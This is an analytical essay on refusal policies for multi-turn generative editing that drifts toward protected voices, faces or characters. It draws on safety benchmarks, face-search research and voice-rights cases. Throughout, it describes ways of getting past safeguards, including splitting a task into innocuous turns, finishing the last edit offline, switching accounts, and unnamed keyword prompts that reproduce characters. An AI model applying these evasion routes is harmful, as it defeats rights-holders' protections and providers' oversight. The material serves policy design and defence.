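# Should AI refusal policies judge single requests or whole sequences of edits that approach a protected voice, likeness or style?

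## Harmless edits that add up to a protected voice, face or style

People who use generative AI systems, software that makes new text, images, sound or video on request, often revise the first result. They ask for a portrait, then for softer light, an older face or a different coat, and the system carries most of the old picture over into the new one. Providers advertise this way of working. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) promotes an image model that follows editing instructions more reliably over several rounds. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) promoted "more control over editing rounds" and reported that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools.

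A turn is one user request and the system's response to it, and a trajectory is the ordered series of turns in one piece of work. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests for models that handle both text and images, defines this formally. At turn t, the system produces output Oₜ from the user's new input Iₜ and the history of earlier inputs and outputs, (I₁, O₁, …, Iₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₁). For image editing, the paper uses a simpler chain of four turns, in which each step takes one new instruction and the latest picture, which carries forward the results of earlier edits.

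Turns are harder to define in live speech. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes voice models that listen and respond continuously, without waiting for a clear end to the user's speech. But someone who builds a synthetic voice by giving instructions and playing back the result still works in turns, and that is the relevant case here.

A trajectory can end at a protected target, which is a work, character, voice or likeness that somebody else has a right to control, or a style that a provider's own rules shield. Convergence is the movement of successive outputs toward such a target, whether or not the user intends it. A refusal policy is the set of rules by which a system declines requests or withholds outputs. Part of it usually sits in the model's training and part in separate filters around the model. Every refusal policy also declines some acceptable requests, a mistake called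 over-refusal. At 4 billion images a week, a rule that wrongly stopped one image in a thousand would stop 4 million.

### Three units of review

Request-level review judges each request without the earlier turns, so almost any small edit passes, such as "Make the voice slightly lower." Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI traditionally trained ChatGPT's models to comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. They found this brittle when intent is unclear and propose safety training that focuses on the output.

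Output-level review judges each output by its resemblance to a protected target, regardless of how the user got there. If a user asks for a famous actor by name but gets a generic baritone that resembles nobody, output-level review allows it, although request-level review would have blocked the request. Output-level review can also catch the actor's voice when a user arrives at it without ever mentioning him, which request-level review would miss.

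Providers combine checks on single requests with reviews of longer histories. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first tests the request against policy. A separate monitor then checks all the text and images going into the generator, and checks the finished image before the user sees it. The card's clearest use of history is in a different area, biological misuse, where OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards and suspends some accounts when it detects a continuing pattern.

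Trajectory-level review judges the current turn together with the earlier turns and outputs. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) lists several moderation systems already in use that check the conversation and not just the latest message, including Meta's Llama Guard, which classifies prompts and responses within a multi-turn exchange. Trajectory-level review can mean anything from rereading every prompt to plotting a similarity score over time or following one account for weeks.

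### An invented example: the narrator's voice

This case and its numbers are invented. A producer making a documentary uses a voice generator to build a synthetic narrator. She names no actor. She asks for a slightly lower pitch, then longer pauses, then a little roughness at the ends of sentences. Software scores each version's similarity to one well-known actor's voice, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (a perfect match), and the refusal policy's protected line is 0.80. The starting voice scores 0.20 and each edit adds 0.04, so after n edits the score is 0.20 + 0.04n.

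A request-level check passes every one of her requests, because nothing in "a little slower" points to the actor. The provider could add any of three rules that use the score:

- A jump filter flags an edit that raises the score by more than 0.10. Each edit raises it by 0.04, so the filter never fires. It would not fire even at edit 20, where the score reaches 1.00.
- An output check withholds any version that scores 0.80 or more. It fires at edit 15.
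- A projection rule extends the recent trend five edits ahead and fires if the extended line reaches 0.80. Five more edits add 0.20, so it fires once the score stands at 0.60, which happens at edit 10.

| Edit | Similarity | Jump filter | Output check | Projection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 0.40 | – | – | – |
| 9 | 0.56 | – | – | – |
| 10 | 0.60 | – | – | fires |
| 14 | 0.76 | – | – | fires |
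| 15 | 0.80 | – | fires | fires |

The jump filter compares each version with the one before it, so it measures the size of the change but not how close the voice now is to the actor's. The output check doesn't need a record of the fourteen earlier versions, but both it and the projection rule need a reference recording of the actor's voice to score against.

Raising the alarm five edits earlier has a drawback. At edit 10, the producer's edited voice is still within the policy's limit. If she had meant to stop at edit 12, with a score of 0.68, the projection rule would have interrupted acceptable work. The example also makes projection look better than it would in practice, because the score climbs in a straight line toward a single known actor, and real editing is usually less direct.

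### Dispersed harm and a finished likeness

Much of the research on harmful sequences deals with a different problem, in which a person who wants dangerous instructions splits the task into innocuous-looking questions, asks them one at a time and puts the answers together. No single answer contains the harm. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) defines the parallel case in privacy, which it calls compositional harm, by three conditions: each step is lawful in itself, the harm would not have occurred if any one step had been missing or different, and a person who reviewed any single step would rightly find nothing wrong. Since that reviewer has made no error, looking more closely at the same step would not help.

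Memory of earlier requests helps monitors detect misuse that is split across them. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes "stateful" defences, which reason over a stored buffer of a user's past queries and responses. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares monitors that read only the current message with monitors that read everything so far. On split-up tasks, the monitors that read everything scored higher with all nine models that ran both. The gain in AUC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, ranged from 0.033 to 0.089. The test data are synthetic, and the paper presents the result as confirming only the direction of the effect. Monitors without memory already scored above 0.90 with three of the models (Gemma, Qwen3.6 and Llama 3.1 70B), so the pieces of a split-up task apparently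 reveal more than the theory suggests.

*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 55 short picture stories in which every panel is ordinary and only the sequence is hateful. In one, a news presenter holds up a photograph of a cat, the next panel calls it a friend in Europe, and the last calls it food in China. The researchers ran the stories in two languages and three drawing styles on five image generators, for a total of 4,950 attempts. Depending on the generator, 2.2% to 6.2% of attempts failed, and 80.4% to 99.0% of the completed stories conveyed the hateful meaning. Even when shown all the panels together, the best existing detector recognised only 67.5% of the hateful sets. A monitor that read all the prompts so far at each turn caught 97.3% of hateful sequences and wrongly flagged 1.82% of harmless ones, or two out of 110. That test was small, with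 110 sequences of each kind, and half of its sequences were hateful, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic.

Leng and colleagues distinguish their problem from attacks that change one picture step by step until that picture is itself hateful. The producer's edits to the narrator's voice work like those step-by-step changes, because each edit replaces the version before it and the effect of all fifteen accumulates in one recording. The last panel of a picture story doesn't convey the point of the sequence by itself, but a stranger who heard only the final recording, knowing nothing about how she made it, might well recognise the actor.

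In convergent editing, the finished likeness appears whole in one output, so a check that sees only that output can often, but not always, catch it. Lee and colleagues tested two commercial systems from 2025 and found that both produced harmful images more often through four-turn editing than through a single request. The rates were 31.3% against 26.4% for GPT-5 and 53.9% against 44.0% for Gemini 2.5. These figures average over violence, sexual content, hate and other categories, and intellectual property and likeness make up only one part. Some open models showed the opposite pattern, with OmniGen2's rate falling from 55.8% on single requests to 17.4% in multi-turn editing. The commercial results show that harmful images got past the safeguards. They don't show whether stopping those images would have required a record of the earlier turns or only a better check of the final image, and most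 of the dispute over a policy on likenesses is about which of the two is needed.

### What the history can still add

Even when the output contains the whole likeness, earlier turns may contain information that it lacks, such as evidence of purpose. If the producer had written at edit 3 that the production could not afford the actor and wanted to get as close as possible, her later request for a slower delivery would mean something different. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, gives a starker example. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who says he wants the knife to kill his sister, and it may stay more wary for the rest of that interaction even if the user says he was joking.

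They also recommend imagining a thousand different people sending the same message and choosing the response that suits the whole group, and they mention that this helps when a task is split into harmless-looking chunks. Nearly everyone who asks for a lower voice wants nothing more than that. But the people who would ask for it after fourteen particular earlier requests are a narrower group, and the right response to them may differ. The same document warns that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe.

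The projection rule also triggers five edits earlier than the output check, when the producer has less work to lose and the provider could still respond with something milder than a refusal. OpenAI's milder steps for its voice models include steering a response, interrupting it and playing a spoken safety message. It reserves ending the conversation for higher-risk cases.

History may also help with borderline resemblance. Scores of 0.79 and 0.81 hardly differ, and any real measurement of likeness has some error. The same audio, with a score near the line, looks like copying if the producer began by uploading a clip of the actor, but more like an accident of two similar voices if she began with a recording of her brother.

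A user can also take the last step elsewhere. The producer can export version 14, at 0.76, and lower the pitch once more in ordinary audio software. The output check never fires, because the system never makes the version that crosses the threshold. A record of the trajectory would at least show where the voice was heading. But if she makes the first fourteen edits elsewhere and uploads the result, the provider can inspect only one turn and has only the output to judge. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* raises a related difficulty, that users may switch accounts to escape a defence that depends on a stable identity.

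### The question, and why law bears on it

When each request is acceptable on its own but the outputs move toward a protected target, should a refusal policy judge the request, the output or the whole sequence? The choice matters most when these would lead to different decisions. Judging the sequence can differ from judging the output in two ways. A policy that considers the sequence might refuse an output that is acceptable on its own because of how the user has been approaching the target. It might also allow an output that is too close to the target because the record shows an innocent origin. Someone could accept either of these decisions and reject the other.

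Law is a useful guide because it defines most of the protected targets and because courts have long had to separate facts about a finished work from facts about how it was made. Copyright protects works and characters, and the right of publicity lets people control commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. In US copyright law, substantial similarity concerns how closely a work resembles the protected expression in an earlier one. Access, a real opportunity to have seen or heard the earlier work, concerns the maker's history. Independent creation, which means making a similar work without copying, also concerns that history and defeats a copyright claim. The law is an imperfect guide, though, because a court rules after the event with evidence from both sides, while a provider applying a refusal policy has to decide within seconds, usually before anyone has published anything. Providers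 can also forbid more than the law does, as some do with the styles of living artists.

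## How repeated choices reach a target that no request names

A user can steer a system to a particular face or voice without describing it, by choosing among examples. The system might offer four portraits. The user picks the one closest to the face they have in mind, the system produces four variations on it, and the user picks again. The user judges the resemblance by eye or ear, so they never have to name the person. After a general opening request, the user may write only "the second one", "the fourth", "the first again".

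Repeated choices work because people recognise a face far more easily than they describe one. Chumbalov, Maystre and Grossglauser (2019) observe in *Scalable and Efficient Comparison-based Search without Features* that most people would struggle to draw a friend's face well enough for a computer to search with, but could tell almost with certainty whether a photograph showed that friend.

### How many choices it takes

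Information theory gives a lower limit on the number of choices a user needs to single out one person. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely, and n such answers can separate 2ⁿ possibilities. Singling out one of about 8 billion living people therefore takes log₂(8,000,000,000), or about 33 bits. A choice among four equally likely candidates carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Sixteen of these choices can separate about 4.3 billion people and seventeen about 17 billion, so the user needs at least 17 error-free choices.

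Finding a famous face takes fewer choices. If the target is one of 10,000 well-known people, the search needs 13.3 bits, and seven choices are enough. Showing more candidates at once also helps, but less than one might expect. With 18 faces shown, each choice carries up to 4.2 bits, and finding one person among everyone in the world still takes eight choices.

Some famous people are also much likelier targets than others. *Comparison-Based Learning with Rank Nets* (2012) presents a search method whose expected number of comparisons is at most a multiple of the target distribution's entropy. Entropy here is the average number of bits needed to identify a target, given these unequal chances. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all searches aim at the 100 best-known people and half at the other 9,900. The entropy falls from 13.3 bits to about 11, or five and a half perfect choices on average.

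Real choices carry much less than 2 bits. A choice among four candidates carries the full 2 bits only if the candidates divide the remaining possibilities into equal quarters and the user never picks the wrong one. Chumbalov and colleagues model the user's mistakes. When the user compares two candidates, the probability of picking the one closer to the target is Φ(d/σ), where d is the target's distance from the boundary halfway between the candidates, σ is the unreliability of the user's judgement, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is ½ when d is zero and approaches 1 as d grows. Late in a search, every candidate is a small variation on the same face, so d is small and the user's answers are close to random. Chumbalov and colleagues prove that their search method still converges on the target given enough answers, but progress slows.

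Even modest unreliability greatly reduces the information a choice carries. A two-way choice that is right 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bits instead of 1, and one that is right 75% of the time carries about 0.19.

Chumbalov and colleagues also tested their method on people. They collected photographs of 513 well-known actors and showed users four at a time. The user clicked on the face most like the actor they were looking for, and the search ended when that actor appeared among the four. The software learned which faces resemble each other from earlier users' clicks, without measuring any facial features. Five recruits each ran ten searches at every stage of the software's learning. Once it had learned from about 10,000 comparisons, a search took about two minutes at roughly five seconds a choice, which implies about 24 choices. Five perfect choices would have been enough to find one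 actor among 513, while showing faces at random would have taken 64 rounds on average.

So each real choice provided a little under 0.4 bits of information. At that rate, finding one of 10,000 famous people would take about 35 choices, and finding one person in 8 billion would take about 88. This is a rough extrapolation from five people and one interface, but it suggests that a real search would take dozens of turns rather than the seven or seventeen calculated for ideal choices. Searches were similarly long in a different system, described in *Image Retrieval with a Bayesian Model of Relevance Feedback* (2016), where users who repeatedly clicked on the image most like a given target needed 20 rounds on average to reach it.

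Popularity made the actors easier to find. The system had 1,567 comparisons involving Halle Berry and 16 involving Kumail Nanjiani, and the half of the actors with the most data took fewer rounds to reach.

### From finding a picture to making one

Those searches ran through a stock of finished photographs that included the target. A generative system has to make the face. Suchow, Peterson and Griffiths (2018), in *Learning a face space for experiments on human identity*, trained a neural network on 3,353 portraits so that every point in an abstract space corresponded to a face and nearby points to similar faces. The search began at one point, usually the centre. In each round the software added random changes to that point to make a line-up of portraits, and ten people ranked the portraits by their resemblance to a target such as Barack Obama. The next starting point was

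θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

where θₜ is the current point, εᵢ is the random change that produced portrait i, Fᵢ is that portrait's average score, n is the number of portraits, σ is the size of the random changes and α sets how far to move. In words, the search moves in the direction of the changes that people liked. The people knew whom they were looking for, but the network received only their rankings. The authors report that ten rounds were enough to reach the right region of the space. They did not test whether strangers could name the result, and reaching the right region is easier than reaching one exact face.

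*CG-GAN* (2019) notes that earlier researchers had found it hard to evolve an image toward a specific target. Its solution was to let users freeze a feature once it looked right, so that later rounds varied only the rest of the face. A user of a modern image editor can do much the same by asking for edits that keep the eyes unchanged.

### Naming rates for police composites

The best evidence on how far repeated selection can go comes from facial composites, the pictures of suspects that police build from a witness's memory. Older "feature" systems ask the witness to choose eyes, a nose and a mouth separately. EvoFIT, a British system, shows a screen of whole faces or inner faces. The witness picks the best overall matches, and the software combines their characteristics into a new set of faces. After a couple of cycles, the witness adjusts overall properties such as age and weight, corrects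 individual features and adds hair.

To test these systems, researchers show a volunteer an unfamiliar face. Usually a day or two later, the volunteer builds a composite with an operator who has never seen the target. Other people who know the target well then try to name the composite without prompting. A correct name is a useful measure because it shows that someone who had no part in making the composite can recognize a particular person in it.

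*A Decade of Evolving Composite Techniques* (Frowd, Erickson and colleagues, 2015) pooled 23 studies with 6,464 naming responses. After adjustment for the delay, the type of interview and other conditions, viewers correctly named 56.0% of EvoFIT composites, 21.7% of artists' sketches and 14.7% of composites from feature systems. The 56.0% is a statistical estimate and seems high, since the rates in individual EvoFIT experiments with a delay of one or two days ran from 17.6% to 53.8%. But viewers named only 0% to 11.3% of feature-system composites after two days, so the advantage of selecting whole faces does not depend on the adjustment. Two of the paper's authors, Charlie Frowd and Peter Hancock, also helped to develop EvoFIT.

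Selection alone was not enough, however. In an early test reported in Frowd, Hancock and Carson's *EvoFIT*, viewers named 10% of the composites made with the new system, against 17% for E-FIT, which builds a face from separately chosen features. *'Co-evolving' a new way to catch criminals* (Frowd, Skelton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the new system's naming rate later rose from about 5% to 25% and then to 45%. Much of the gain came from blurring, and later hiding, the hair, ears and neck while the witness made choices. People attend mostly to these outer parts when a face is unfamiliar, but rely more on the eyes, nose and mouth when they know the face. How much information a choice carries therefore depends on what the screen leads the user to compare.

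In a police trial that followed in Lancashire, 20% of EvoFIT composites led directly to the identification of a suspect. In a later trial in Humberside, with improved procedures, 60% led to an identification, and 29% of those cases ended in a conviction. These trials are weaker evidence of resemblance than the laboratory tests, because an identified suspect may be the wrong person and police also have other evidence to work with.

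*Drawing the Artist*, an undated manuscript, shows how little this process depends on words. Ten artists and ten non-artists each looked for 30 seconds at a character from the British soap opera *EastEnders*, which none of them watched. About a day later, they each built an EvoFIT composite by choosing from screens of 18 faces. Fans of the programme correctly named the artists' composites 51% of the time and the non-artists' 32%, although the artists had given fewer descriptive details in interviews beforehand, 80 against 124. A filter that read only users' descriptions would therefore have had less information about the group that produced the more recognisable likenesses.

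Recognition did not require a close match either. People who saw one artist's composite beside the photograph rated its likeness only 3.5 out of 7, yet 80% of the fans named it correctly. This makes it hard to set the similarity threshold that output-level review needs.

The fans also named the wrong character in 50 of their 100 responses to the non-artists' composites. They knew that every face came from the same cast, which encouraged guessing. Even so, a user who tries to make one character's face can end up with a face that viewers take for another character's.

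Someone using an image generator might do better or worse than these witnesses. A witness works from a fading memory of a stranger, while a user may have the actor's photograph on screen. In the 2015 analysis, the estimated rate of correct naming was 42.0% when the volunteer built the composite immediately and 12.3% after one or two days, so a user with a photograph would probably do better. On the other hand, EvoFIT's designers spent years refining it for this one task, and a trained operator usually guides the witness. Someone building a synthetic narrator could use the same procedure, but these experiments didn't cover voices, so they don't show how many rounds it would take.

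### When the model supplies the likeness

When a user searches by repeatedly choosing among a model's outputs, each choice adds information that the requests leave out. That information can also come from the model's training, in which case the user may arrive at a protected character without looking for one.

In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether prompts that don't name a character can still produce a recognisable picture of it. They used 50 popular characters from films, animation and video games, and tested five image generators and one video generator, concentrating on the open image model Playground v2.5. A language model wrote descriptions and keywords for each character without using its name. GPT-4V then judged whether the resulting picture was recognisable as the character, with 82.5% accuracy.

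Playground produced about 60% of the characters when prompts named them, and about 48% when prompts described them in 60 words without names. Prompts with five well-chosen keywords produced almost as many characters as the 60-word descriptions, and prompts with twenty produced more. In one case, two generic keywords consistently produced Nintendo's Mario.

The two ordinary words could describe a huge number of figures, but the system returned one specific, famous one. The most effective keywords were those that appeared most often beside the character's name in LAION, a large collection of captioned images that developers used to train image generators. A model probably learns to associate these words with the character because its training examples so often show them together. When a description leaves details open, the model fills them in from the best-known example. Minor misspellings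 of a character's name generally failed to produce the character, so on these models a few innocent words could work better than a slightly misspelled name.

Convergence may therefore be uneven. In the example of the narrator's voice, every edit raised the similarity score by the same 0.04. But if a model tends to reproduce a famous character, several edits may have little effect before one more ordinary detail makes it produce the whole character. He and colleagues tested complete prompts, not sequences of edits, so they didn't observe such a jump. Still, their results make a steady rise in similarity a poor default assumption for well-known targets. The results also matter for the legal question of copying, since the user may never have had the character in mind.

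The researchers then tried to prevent the resemblance without refusing the request. One method was prompt rewriting, in which a language model replaces the user's request with a more generic version before the generator sees it. The other was a negative prompt, a list of things that the generator should steer away from. Starting from requests that named the character, and averaging over three runs on Playground, they found:

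| Method | Characters detected, out of 50 | Match to the general request, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Prompt rewriting | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Negative prompt with the name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 0.72 |
| Both | 4.3 | 0.81 |

The last column measures whether the picture still had the general traits the user presumably wanted, such as being a cartoon mouse. Combining the methods removed most of the protected characters and slightly raised that score. The combination also worked on the other open image models, but less well on the video model, where detections fell from 28.3 to 11.3. A provider that can move an output away from a protected target has less need to refuse the request.

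But the best version needs to know which character to avoid. For their main tests, He et al. assumed that the provider could identify the character, and they only sketched how it might do so. Identifying the character is easy when a user types the name, but much harder when the user has typed two common words or has spent twenty turns choosing the second picture from the left. Prompt rewriting on its own had a related weakness. The rewrites that failed contained an average of 0.67 of the character's top five associated keywords, compared with 0.39 for those that succeeded.

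These figures are for generators from 2024 and earlier, including Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3. They show that a request doesn't have to name a target to reach it, but the percentages are too old to represent current systems.

### How an editor carries a likeness forward

Whether the user or the model supplies the likeness, an editing system has to preserve it from one turn to the next. *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a dataset and set of tests for multi-turn image editing, distinguishes two ways of doing this. In step-wise editing, the simple chain that Lee and colleagues tested, the editor works from the latest image and the current instruction. Context-aware editing also uses earlier instructions and images.

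The difference affects how much a reviewer can learn from a single turn. A step-wise editor works only from the latest image and the new instruction, so a reviewer who checks both sees everything the editor will use, including any likeness the user has built up. A context-aware editor can also use information from earlier turns. It can apply a constraint from turn 1 at turn 6, or work out which object "it" refers to. Chen and colleagues include a category of short instructions, in which the user first specifies a change and then asks only for more or less of it. A reviewer who sees only "a bit more" can't tell what the user wants changed, but the editor can get that from the earlier turn.

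Both kinds of editor make mistakes, and the mistakes accumulate. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MT-EditFlow*, attribute this partly to developers training most editors on single edits, whereas in a long session an editor works from its own imperfect outputs. An editor that turns a white horse into a deer at turn 2 can't properly carry out an instruction about the horse at turn 3. The chance of a perfect session also shrinks quickly with length. If each turn succeeds independently with probability p, all K turns succeed with probability pᴷ. An editor that gets 95% of single edits right would then complete eight in a row only 66% of the time, and seventeen in a row 42% of the time.

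Dao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SteerFlow*, explain a more gradual kind of drift in one common family of editors. These convert the original picture into noise and then rebuild it from that noise under a new description. The conversion proceeds in finite steps, so it introduces small errors. Even without those errors, the new description pulls the rebuilding process in a different direction from the one that would restore the original, and the usual technique for making a model follow its prompt closely strengthens the pull. SteerFlow counters this by blending the two directions at each step:

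V_edit = V_source + α(V_target − V_source)

The editor rebuilds the original picture at α = 0 and fully follows the new description at α = 1. The method varies α during the edit to keep the result close to the original, and the paper reports that it extends to multi-turn editing without accumulating drift.

Chen and colleagues tested how well current image editors keep an image's content consistent over eight turns, using 100 sequences of edits. A vision-language model compared each output with the first image, allowing for all the changes requested so far, and scored consistency from 0 to 10.

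| Editor | Turn 1 | Turn 4 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 9.79 | 9.06 | 7.51 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 9.58 | 8.53 | 6.80 |
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 8.72 | 7.82 | 5.81 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite (ByteDance) | 9.60 | 7.69 | 4.52 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 (open) | 9.43 | 7.51 | 5.56 |

Because of the scoring rule, the averages overstate the decline in any sequence that has not yet failed. Once a sequence scores below 6 for consistency or for following instructions, it gets zero for both on every later turn, so the averages combine slow drift with outright failures. Image quality, which the researchers scored separately and never set to zero, barely changed for most of these editors, even as the content of the pictures drifted. Nano Banana Pro's quality score fell from 4.17 to 4.05 out of 5.

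Huang and colleagues also insist on comparing each result with the original image, because an output can look consistent with the previous version even when that version had already moved far from the original. The jump filter in the narrator example can miss gradual change for the same reason.

Drift slows a user who is deliberately approaching a likeness. The editor may get the mouth right at turn 6 and spoil it at turn 7 while changing the light, so the user needs more rounds than the bit calculation allows. Better editors remove that obstacle, and the same consistency that helps an illustrator keep a character's face stable also helps someone close in on a real person's. Better editors should also make fewer unrequested changes, which are one way to reach a protected target by accident. It is unclear how often drift leads to one. Chen and colleagues measured how far pictures moved from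 their starting point, but not whether they moved toward famous faces or characters.

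## Which voices, faces and styles are protected

An output that comes to resemble a famous voice infringes only if someone has a right in that voice. In the United States, most such rights come from state law. Federal copyright protects works such as books, drawings and recordings, and a person's voice or face isn't a work.

### A recording and the voice on it

Suppose the documentary producer's synthetic narrator ends up sounding exactly like the well-known actor, who has recorded audiobooks. The publisher owns the copyright in those recordings. Under section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act, it can stop people from copying the recorded sounds, but it can't stop a new recording that "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds", even if those sounds imitate the original. Fixation means capturing something in a lasting form, such as an audio file.

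The rule covers deliberate imitation too. The House of Representatives' report on the 1976 Act explains that a performer may simulate another's performance "as exactly as possible" without infringing the recording. The words or music are protected separately, so a sound-alike who reads the audiobook's text aloud still needs permission to use the book.

Congress wrote the section with human mimics in mind, but in *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), Judge Paul Oetken, of the federal court in Manhattan, applied it to software. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, had recorded scripts on the freelance site Fiverr for anonymous clients who assured them that the recordings would have only limited uses. They later accused Lovo, which sells text-to-speech software, of using the recordings to clone their voices and offering the clones to subscribers under invented names. Oetken dismissed the claim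 that new speech from the clones infringed the copyright in the old recordings. But he let the actors pursue claims for breach of contract, for deceptive practices and under New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbids using a person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent.

New York's statute protects any living person, so Lehrman and Sage didn't need to show that the public knew their voices. The alleged clones came from their own recordings, so the ruling leaves open whether a voice made to sound the same through a series of edits, without those recordings, would count as theirs.

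### Deliberate imitation of a famous voice

The leading American case on imitation is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1988. Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing one of her hits in a car commercial. When her agent refused, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like the record as she could. The agency had a licence for the song, but the court held that a company commits a wrong under California law if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

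Midler's other claim, under California Civil Code section 3344, failed. The statute forbids the commercial use of a person's voice, but the court read this as the person's actual voice, and the commercial used the backing singer's. Midler's protection against imitation came from California's common law, which judges develop case by case.

Four years later, in *Waits v. Frito-Lay*, the same appeals court upheld most of a large award to Tom Waits over a radio advertisement for Doritos. Waits refused on principle to make commercials, so the ad agency found a singer who could imitate his gravelly voice. Frito-Lay argued that the singer had only borrowed a style. The trial judge had told the jury that the imitation had to be so good that people familiar with Waits's voice believed he was singing. Reminding listeners of him wasn't enough. A narrator who "sounds a bit like" an actor would fall well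 short of this demanding standard.

The producer's record would matter a great deal under *Midler*. If she told the system that she wanted to get close to the actor's voice, that statement is evidence of deliberate imitation that the audio alone could not provide. The claim should fail if she adjusted the voice by ear with nobody in mind, even if the match is perfect. The actor would also have to show that narrating a documentary counts as using his voice to sell a product, which is less obvious than it was for a car commercial.

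### *Greene v. Google*

David Greene, a former host of National Public Radio's *Morning Edition*, is trying to extend *Midler* to a voice that a company built into its software. In his complaint, *Greene v. Google* (2026), he accuses Google of using his voice without permission to develop NotebookLM, which turns a user's documents into a podcast with synthetic hosts. He says the default male host has his tone, cadence and mannerisms. Google says the voice comes from a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*.

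Google moved the case from state to federal court, arguing that Greene's claims were really about the copying of his broadcasts and so were displaced by federal copyright law. In *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Charles Breyer disagreed and sent the case back. He reasoned that all four claims concern NotebookLM's output, and that any copying of broadcasts was only a way of producing it. No recording contains the whole of a person's voice, but copyright can displace a claim about the reuse of a particular recorded performance, as it did when a singer sued Sony over a sample from one of her songs.

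Google also argued that *Midler* was different because a human had done the mimicry. Breyer answered that *Midler* concerns the imitation of voices in general. But his order settled only which court should hear the case, and he didn't rule on whether Google had imitated anyone.

The state court has since let the case continue. Coats (2026), in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, reported on 29 October that a California judge had overruled Google's demurrer, its argument that Greene's claims would fail in law even if every fact he alleged were true. Greene still has to prove those facts.

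Greene may find intention the hardest part to prove. Particle.news reports that his complaint cites a forensic analysis with 53–60% confidence that Google trained the voice on his recordings. That is weak evidence by itself, and it concerns training, whereas his main allegation is that Google deliberately made the host sound like him, by whatever technical means. But evidence that Google used his recordings would help to show that the resemblance was intentional. In Weintraub Tobin's *The Sound of a Lawsuit* (2026), the lawyers Scott Hervey and Richard Buckley also identify the training data and "knowing use" as the key issues.

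Hiring an actor doesn't by itself clear Google, because Ford's agency had hired a singer too. If Google chose the actor for sounding like Greene, the case looks like *Midler*. If nobody at Google had Greene in mind, it looks like a case of two people who happen to have similar voices, for which *Midler* gives no remedy.

### What the Tokyo court decided about Kenjiro Tsuda

Kenjiro Tsuda is a Japanese voice actor with a famously deep voice, best known as Kento Nanami in the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. In November 2025 he sued the company that operates TikTok over more than 180 videos about urban legends and the paranormal, which he said used an AI clone of his voice for narration. The anonymous account that posted them was called "Nanami" and had more than 200,000 subscribers. The company argued that the voice sounded like Tsuda's but wasn't his. Automaton West's *Seto Kaiba and Kento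 Nanami voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda sues TikTok* reports that the company called it a "generic male" voice.

The Tokyo District Court dismissed Kenjiro Tsuda's claim on 30 September 2026. Amber V (2026), in *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed*, explains that TikTok no longer had the videos on its platform or in its archives, so the court had nothing to order deleted. But the court accepted, for the first time in Japan, that the right of publicity can cover a voice.

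Reports differ on whether the court found that this account had infringed Tsuda's right. Yamaguchi's Associated Press report, *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, which is based on a court document, suggests that it did. It reports that Presiding Judge Aya Takahashi called unauthorised use with an obvious intention to exploit the commercial appeal of Tsuda's voice "an infringement of publicity rights". But the newsletter *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), citing the trade publication Music Business Worldwide, reports that the court didn't decide whether anyone had infringed Tsuda's own rights. News On Japan's *Tokyo Court Recognizes Voice Rights in Landmark AI Ruling* also describes a general rule, that using AI voices resembling those of celebrities "can constitute" infringement.

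The narrower interpretation is more likely to be right. A court that dismisses a demand for deletion because the videos are already gone does not need to decide whether they were unlawful. Even Yamaguchi's sentence can be read as describing what would infringe the right, without saying that the court found the "Nanami" account had done so. The ruling is therefore best treated as recognising the right and stating a rule, but not as finding that the account broke that rule.

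The rule builds on the Supreme Court of Japan's *2009 (Ju) 2056* (2012), a case about a magazine's use of photographs of the pop duo Pink Lady. The court held that using a person's name or portrait without permission is unlawful if the sole purpose is to exploit the person's power to attract customers, typically by selling the portrait as a product or putting it in an advertisement. Pink Lady lost because the magazine had used the photographs to illustrate an article about dieting with the duo's dance routines.

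Lawyers had been unsure how far Japanese law protected voices. The Japanese law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2026) thought voices were unlikely to come under the portrait right, which protects people from having their appearance photographed or published without consent. In August 2026, an expert panel under the Justice Ministry concluded that voices should have the same protection as portraits, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel OKs Protection of Right of Voice*. The ministry wants businesses to use the panel's report as guidance.

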